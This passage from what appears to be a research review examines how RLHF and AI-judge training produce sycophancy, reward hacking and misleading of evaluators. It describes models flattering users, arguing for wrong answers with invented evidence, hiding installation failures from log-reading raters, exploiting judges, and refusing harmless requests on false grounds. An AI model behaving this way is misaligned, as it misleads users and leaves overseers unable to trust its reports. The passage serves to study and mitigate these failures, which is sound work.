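### Where the reward gap comes from

In the raters' data, the gap comes from what Shapira and colleagues call *mixed pairs*, comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. A choice between two agreeing responses shows which is the better written, but gives no direct evidence about whether raters prefer agreement. The paper measures the raters' bias on a prompt by averaging the log-odds over mixed pairs:

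$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ agrees, $y_0$ corrects, and $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. Real choices fit the model only roughly, so the paper also proves a version that allows for error. If every win probability lies between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap as long as the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average.

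Agreeing responses can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so servile that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

The bias is toward agreeing with whoever wrote the prompt, so it can favor opposite answers for two users who disagree. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias, because each prompt still reveals which view to agree with.

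### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included a hint or challenge from the user, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to prioritize accuracy. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three models, so size didn't help within this range.

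These figures may partly reflect style. A model instructed to support the user may write more warmly or confidently, and the paper did not control for length or sentiment.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's ordinary responses. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This was partly expected because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the result does show that a gap measured on responses written to order carries over to another model's ordinary responses. After PPO training, that second model was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point.

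### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

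No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points when the others were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first, and truthfulness also helped. A six-point advantage, or a 56% preference, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. In the muscle example, even that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 53% with a $\beta$ of 4.

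For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, with 4,096 samples, to find convincing responses that endorsed the error. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the false responses, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

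Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when the reward model was used for best-of-N sampling from an earlier model, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or follow their wrong suggestions. Sycophancy fell further when the conversations it scored began with a request for truthful answers. This suggests that the reward model penalised false agreement, but less than it could have.

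A later paper from a team at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), argues that much of the apparent preference for flattery is justified, because users are often right. The team graded responses in three preference datasets by how much they validated the user, and labelled whether the user's claim was sound. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

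| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so the preference for validation is weak overall. In each dataset, it is above average for valid factual claims. Both findings weaken the explanation that raters simply like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Similarly, Hahm and colleagues' reward model mistakenly learned to favor the word "AI" because it appeared in good answers.

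The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims stands out. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, because that person already holds the belief in question. Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own questions, so the figure fits the conjecture. But the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and instructions, so a proper test would have the prompt's writer and a stranger judge the same responses.

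### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

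OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The mean-gap condition shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.7 above corrections. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, corrections score 0.1 higher overall, and a $\beta$ of 4 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 22%. At 40% of the weight, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and its rate rises from 30% to 39%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no weights. Its diagnosis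 was also early and was not backed by an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead largely because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Users' approval was thus both part of the reward and a test of the result, so the test missed the same problem as the reward. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalise flattery that users come to regret, but, as with recommender systems, it can also reward the model for changing users in lasting ways.

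### Sycophancy before any ratings

A rival explanation is that models are already sycophantic before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. Across three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised training were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

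This is good evidence that ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one. It is limited as evidence about RLHF because all three models were trained with DPO or a related method, not reinforcement learning against a reward model. Another limit is that supervised training can pass on the effects of earlier ratings. OpenAI's account describes training on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and an existing model may have learned to flatter from its own raters' judgments.

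A small average change can also hide large changes on individual prompts. Suppose a policy agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of prompts the reward favours agreement by 0.5, and on the rest it favours correction by 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 4, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second. The overall rate is still 30%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would show no effect of training.

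*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages on moral judgements. In most lineages, models yielded to users before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when instruction-style data entered the later part of pretraining. Between the base model and the released model, the rate at which models changed their judgement when given an opposing opinion typically rose or fell by 0.11. But the base model poorly predicted which questions the released model would yield on. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning predicted part of that pattern, and the checkpoint after DPO predicted most of it.

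Different kinds of sycophancy may have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's, which is reasonable to learn from human text. The base models rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason, but every post-trained checkpoint showed this behaviour. Some of those checkpoints had only supervised post-training, so ratings in the preference stage can't be the whole cause of this behaviour either.

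Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models, with no change to the models.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. Current models do much better on plain facts. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight of them, with their reasoning modes switched off, in four-turn conversations under 13 kinds of pressure, and all eight almost always held on to well-established facts. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. The kind of pressure mattered little. Simple repetition worked 15% of the time, slightly more often than fallacies or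 emotional appeals.

A single sycophancy score is a poor summary of a model, as Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show with eleven commercial models. Each model judged whether an action in a short moral story was wrong, and then received one line of pushback. Some lines stated the opposite opinion and others only questioned the answer. These figures give the rise in changed verdicts, in percentage points, over a control without the line:

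| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across models, how easily a model gave way when a user questioned it was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to a stated opinion. Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's test, Sonnet 5 was steadier than Sonnet 4.6 when a user questioned it, but it gave way far more often to a stated opinion. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed and a changed verdict on a moral story isn't always an error.

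Claude Opus 5 didn't yield to either line, even on stories where its own answers varied between attempts. For most of the other models, the lines had far larger effects on stories where their own answers varied. This resembles the role of $p(1-p)$ in the theorem, although Huang and Zhang measured finished models, not the effect of training. Sycophancy now seems to be mainly a problem where the model is unsure or the user's claim is hard to check, where raters are also least able to notice it.

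### Three ways to get the same 62%

Nothing in the amplification theorem depends on *why* raters prefer agreement. At least three groups of raters would choose the agreeing response in the muscle example 62% of the time:

| Raters' reason | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness: 62% choose the response that is kinder to the user | All know the claim is false | All still know it |
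| Shared error: believers choose agreement 90% of the time, and the rest 20% | 60% believe the claim | The same 60% believe it |
| Persuasion: the same choices as for shared error | Nobody has a view | The agreeing response has convinced 60% |

Persuasion, politeness and shared error all produce the same reward gap and the same rise to 76% agreement, but only persuasion is influence. In the other two cases, the response earns its reward by matching a disposition the rater already had, which is exploitation in the sense used for frozen reward models. The test for an instrumental control incentive gives the same result. If polite raters, or raters who share the error, had read a different response first, their beliefs about muscle and their ratings would be the same, so the policy earns no extra reward by controlling those beliefs.

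Sycophancy shows that reward depends on evaluators' tendencies, including ones they might not defend, and that training would amplify persuasion if persuasion raised ratings. It doesn't show that models learn to change what evaluators believe.

An experiment with AI judges instead of people supports the same point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model against judges whose scoring instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with instructions stressing these values showed about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the one trained with instructions playing them down. The written instructions were enough to create the bias, and the policy did not need to change its judge.

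Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment comes closer to testing persuasion. The crowd-workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had less reason to feel flattered. They had no internet access, and the false responses had been selected to be convincing. But the experiment recorded only which response each worker preferred. The hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and the workers may have already believed many of them.

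The distinction is less clear when agreement strengthens a weakly held belief. The user in the muscle example might say they are "really not sure", then become certain once the model agrees. Yang and colleagues cite research that links conversations with sycophantic models to more extreme attitudes and overconfidence. If greater certainty also led users to rate the response higher, part of the reward would come from influence. Preference datasets can't show whether this happens, because they record people's choices but not how sure they were beforehand. Researchers could ask raters for their confidence before and after reading a response, and check whether agreement still earns higher ratings from those whose confidence didn't change.

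## Whether trained models mislead the people and models that grade them

Records of raters' choices don't show whether a response persuaded anyone, because politeness or an error the rater already believed can produce the same choices. Tasks with known answers are more informative because researchers can tell when an evaluator has come to believe something false. For each experiment, it matters whether training scored every response once, whether the response changed what the evaluator believed, and whether the trained model misled evaluators more than the starting model did. The comparison with the starting model is needed because models make convincing mistakes before RLHF too.

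### The robot hand

The oldest example dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on the choices of non-experts who compared pairs of short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). One robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, it instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

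People compared clips that were already finished, so the robot gained nothing by changing what they would see later. The pose earned reward because it gave viewers a false belief about where the hand was. If the hand had stopped the same distance short of the object but off to one side, viewers would have seen the gap. The example is an anecdote, with no figures for how many viewers the pose fooled or how often the robot used it.

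### Wrong answers that raters approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people in two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

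Wen and colleagues trained both models with PPO against a fixed source of reward. For the questions, they tried a "task-specific" reward model, fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and a "general" one, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

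New raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students, mostly of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions or problems. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements. The models' true accuracy barely changed, but the raters' judgements did:

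| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

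The last row covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions picked the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. Raters accepted that answer 41% of the time with the old argument and 65% of the time with the new one. This comparison is close to the check for an output-dependent target, in which someone sets the output and sees whether the judgement changes.

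Wen and colleagues also found that error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't account for the result. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, because raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed all the tests that raters wrote. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited invented evidence that raters found more believable.

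In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for true correctness. The models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often than those of models trained on imperfect rewards. Raters of programs became more confident and better calibrated. Raters of answers more often said they were unsure, because this training didn't improve the explanations. So the misleading outputs came from what the reward measured, not from optimisation alone.

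Each output received one score from a frozen reward model or a fixed pair of tests, so the policy had nobody to influence during training. It learned to score well on a proxy for human judgement, and its outputs then misled people who judged in a similar way.

### Could the model have answered honestly?

The main criticism of the experiment is that the models were given too little information. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. So the policy usually had too little information to work out the right answer,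 and the reward model had too little to identify it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter (always A or always B) about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward setting with full stories, a newer Llama model that could read them, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they used the newer model with the stories cut as in the original, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts can't fully explain the original result. They had the computing budget to rerun only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human study.

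Wen and colleagues reply in an online version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

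People did accept these wrong answers more often, but the criticism makes this weaker evidence about ordinary training. In the earlier program-repair example, a false claim had an advantage only when the policy couldn't do the repair. Cutting the stories similarly left the policy unable to answer most of the questions.

Nobody asked people to judge the rerun's answers, so we also don't know whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If they did, by as much as in the original general-reward setting, raters would accept 70% of wrong answers after training, up from 47% before. But wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of all answers, so raters would be misled slightly less often, by about 20% of all answers instead of 24%.

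The programming task had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs is therefore the stronger evidence, although it comes from ten raters.

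### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters with more time might have caught many of these errors, but more time doesn't help when raters can't see the evidence, such as when a software agent's user sees only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed RLHF in that situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In a blog summary of the paper, they cite the robot hand as an early case because its viewers saw it from only one angle.

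Let $s$ be the full sequence of events, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $o(s)$ the part the rater observes. The rater has to guess what happened, so they judge the sequence by its expected value under their belief $B$:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore trains the policy to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, when the goal was to maximise $J$, the average of $G$. The rater's mistake on a sequence is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

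$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate is larger than the reference policy's and it scores higher on $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate is smaller but its true value $J$ is lower, so it gives up real value to make a better impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

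They prove that if what the rater observes depends only on what happened, with no randomness, RLHF can go wrong only in these two ways. Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the first must show deceptive inflation or overjustification (or both) relative to the second. The reason is short. Averaging the definitions over a policy's behaviour gives

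$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

where the bars denote averages. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that the average overestimate is larger or the average underestimate is smaller. A larger overestimate together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. The result also covers DPO.

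In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and getting CUDA to work earns 10 more. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure by suppressing the error message loses 1 more. The rater reads only the log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. The table shows two cases, with the best policy and the policy that looks best to the rater in bold.

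| What the agent does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of it thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater values it at −2, the average of −5 and 1. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent value by 2 points and lowers its true value by 1. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these rewards, RLHF would stop favoring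 that policy only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

The second case shows that a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Installing CUDA now succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the rater is 90% sure that a log with no CUDA output means a hidden failure, which makes stopping look terrible. RLHF therefore selects an agent that tries to install CUDA and leaves any errors visible. The attempt will probably fail, but the rater can see from the log that the agent hid nothing. This is called overjustification, because the rater's beliefs become accurate at the expense of a worse result than stopping would have given.

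The agent in this example misleads the rater within a single episode that is judged once, so it doesn't need to affect later inputs. The booking assistant did much the same when it falsely reported success to simulated users. The theory depends on the rater's beliefs lagging behind changes in the policy. Lang and colleagues note that if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. A rater who tried to run CUDA the next day would also discover the failure, which is the reason for giving feedback in hindsight.

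Lang and colleagues tested the theory with synthetic raters, so their results show what training would reward but not how often people misjudge silence. They also trained policies with a reward-learning method that accounts for what the rater could see, and this method found the truly best policy in three of four cases. In the remaining case, listed first in the table, the agent still learned to hide errors because different values for the hidden outcomes would have produced the same feedback.

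### Judges without an answer key

Like a frozen reward model, an AI judge with fixed parameters isn't changed by the responses it scores, so no response affects how it scores a later one. But a response can still lead the judge to a false conclusion about that response, much as an argument can mislead a human rater.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school arithmetic problems using the models' own judgements as the reward, with no answer key and with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if every correct answer passed, the judge must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers before training and at least 92% afterwards. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers,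 so the errors weren't peculiar to one judge. As with the shortened stories, the policy was bad at the task in this experiment. Zhou points out that the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is right 95% of the time has little room for this kind of gain.

Training against a judge can also reduce errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested judges without an answer key at different levels of strictness. At the default level, models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judge had rewarded per 100 training questions. As the researchers made the judge stricter, one model's rate of wrong answers fell from 31% to 2%, and another's from 18% to 0.4%. But the models also became more cautious. At a strict setting, they learned only about one rewarded wrong answer per 100 training questions, but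 withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions. How strict the developer makes the judge therefore partly determines whether its mistakes produce confident errors or needless refusals.

### Stronger judges as a check

Most open-ended tasks have no true accuracy to measure, so researchers usually compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy has probably found a flaw in the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this comparison but cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

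Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how much that caution matters. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the stronger judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. They then trained three models against the smaller judges with GRPO.

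With judges that scored directly, most policies eventually reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the stronger judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and gave false grounds for refusing. The stronger judge rated these useless answers highly, and rewriting its instructions to target the pattern didn't help.

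The same policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of two far more capable models, Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). The two other models trained this way didn't do as well on the benchmark. A standard test of the judges didn't reveal the problem. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly agreed with the stronger judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against the two judges ended up with very different scores.

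A related policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, comes closest to changing a judge's belief. It added its own requirements to its answers, and GPT-4.1, when judging, tended to treat them as the user's. The judge then compared the two answers against requirements the user hadn't set. The response had changed the standard used to score it without changing the judge's parameters.

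A model can also gain reward without leading the judge to a false conclusion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to give medical answers. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the model it started from. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check one by one, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubric. The judges could have applied every criterion correctly and still produced this result, because the rubric left out things that matter. In this report's terms, the trained model exploited a fixed flaw.

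Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and watched policies learn to exploit them. Because the biases were there before training began, the policies can't have created them. This set-up helps find when in a run exploitation starts, but it provides little evidence about persuasion.

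### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. All three tasks involve trying to influence an audience. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people (played by GPT-4o-mini) read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. A second training method, which usually won more votes, also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. No message affected which product or story came next.

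El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material. The table gives results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its starting model, minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain in points | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
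| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

These results sound larger as relative changes. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's posts, which is about three more flagged posts in every hundred. Flagged messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But misinformation and success with the audience don't always rise together. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more votes, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales.

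El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants said which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy the product, and they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The study did not measure what they believed about the products. False claims probably explain little of this 6.2-point gain over an even split. GPT-4o flagged about 0.3 more pitches per hundred after training, and even if each of these turned an even contest into a certain win, they would raise the win rate by less than 0.2 points. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts attributes at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain to false claims. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of each model's gain came from something else.

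## Changing how ratings are collected and used

A response can change what the rater believes, which affects the rating and therefore the reward. A developer who wants to keep training on ratings can try to break any of these links. Researchers designed most of the available methods for other problems, such as recommenders that shift people's tastes or robots that interfere with their own reward signal. These methods don't always work when a rater has to read a response before judging it.

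### Predicting what the original user would click

Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that earns reward when a user clicks on its posts, and so can gain by changing the user's opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer affects the reward, so the recommender gains nothing from it. The recommender can still raise its reward by choosing posts that fit the user's original preferences, which is what its designers want.

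This works only if the predictor describes the user as they were before the posts influenced them. If developers train it on logs from people who had already scrolled through polarising posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

An RLHF reward model looks similar, because developers train it in advance and freeze it. But its data come from raters who read each response in full before choosing. Showing responses one at a time stops earlier responses from influencing the rater, but the response being judged still can. In the program-repair example, the reward model learned partly from raters whom the false claim had already convinced. To copy the recommender's design, developers would need to know how those raters would have judged the claim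 with the beliefs they held before reading it, and many of them would have had no beliefs about the program.

### Ignoring effects that pass through a person's beliefs

The predicted-click design is a special case of a more general method from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They single out the "delicate" parts of an agent's environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective gives an action credit for its effects on reward, except for those that pass through the delicate part. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

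$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $Z$ is the delicate part, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that $Z$ would have had under the default.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and an ordinary agent barges them into the river to get past. With a path-specific objective, the developer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

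Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did to some extent even with random recommendations. An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit that it is hard to prove. Over several time steps, developers also can't measure the reward in the formula from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions.

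In RLHF, the delicate part would be the rater's belief about the answer. Developers would have to score each response as if the rater held the belief they would have had after seeing a default response, such as a blank page. Even if someone could measure this score, a response that corrected a rater's mistake would score badly, because it would be scored as if the rater still believed the mistake. To reward corrections but not deception, developers would have to score responses as if the rater held an accurate belief instead of the default one.

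### Rating one action and carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents that can interfere with the channel that delivers their feedback. At each step, the policy independently draws two actions from the same distribution. The agent carries out one, $a$, and the supervisor rates the other, $k$, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating.

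Suppose that carrying out $a$ adds an amount $c(a)$ to whatever rating arrives next, as pressing a button on a scoreboard might. If $\delta(k)$ is the supervisor's true rating of the query, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

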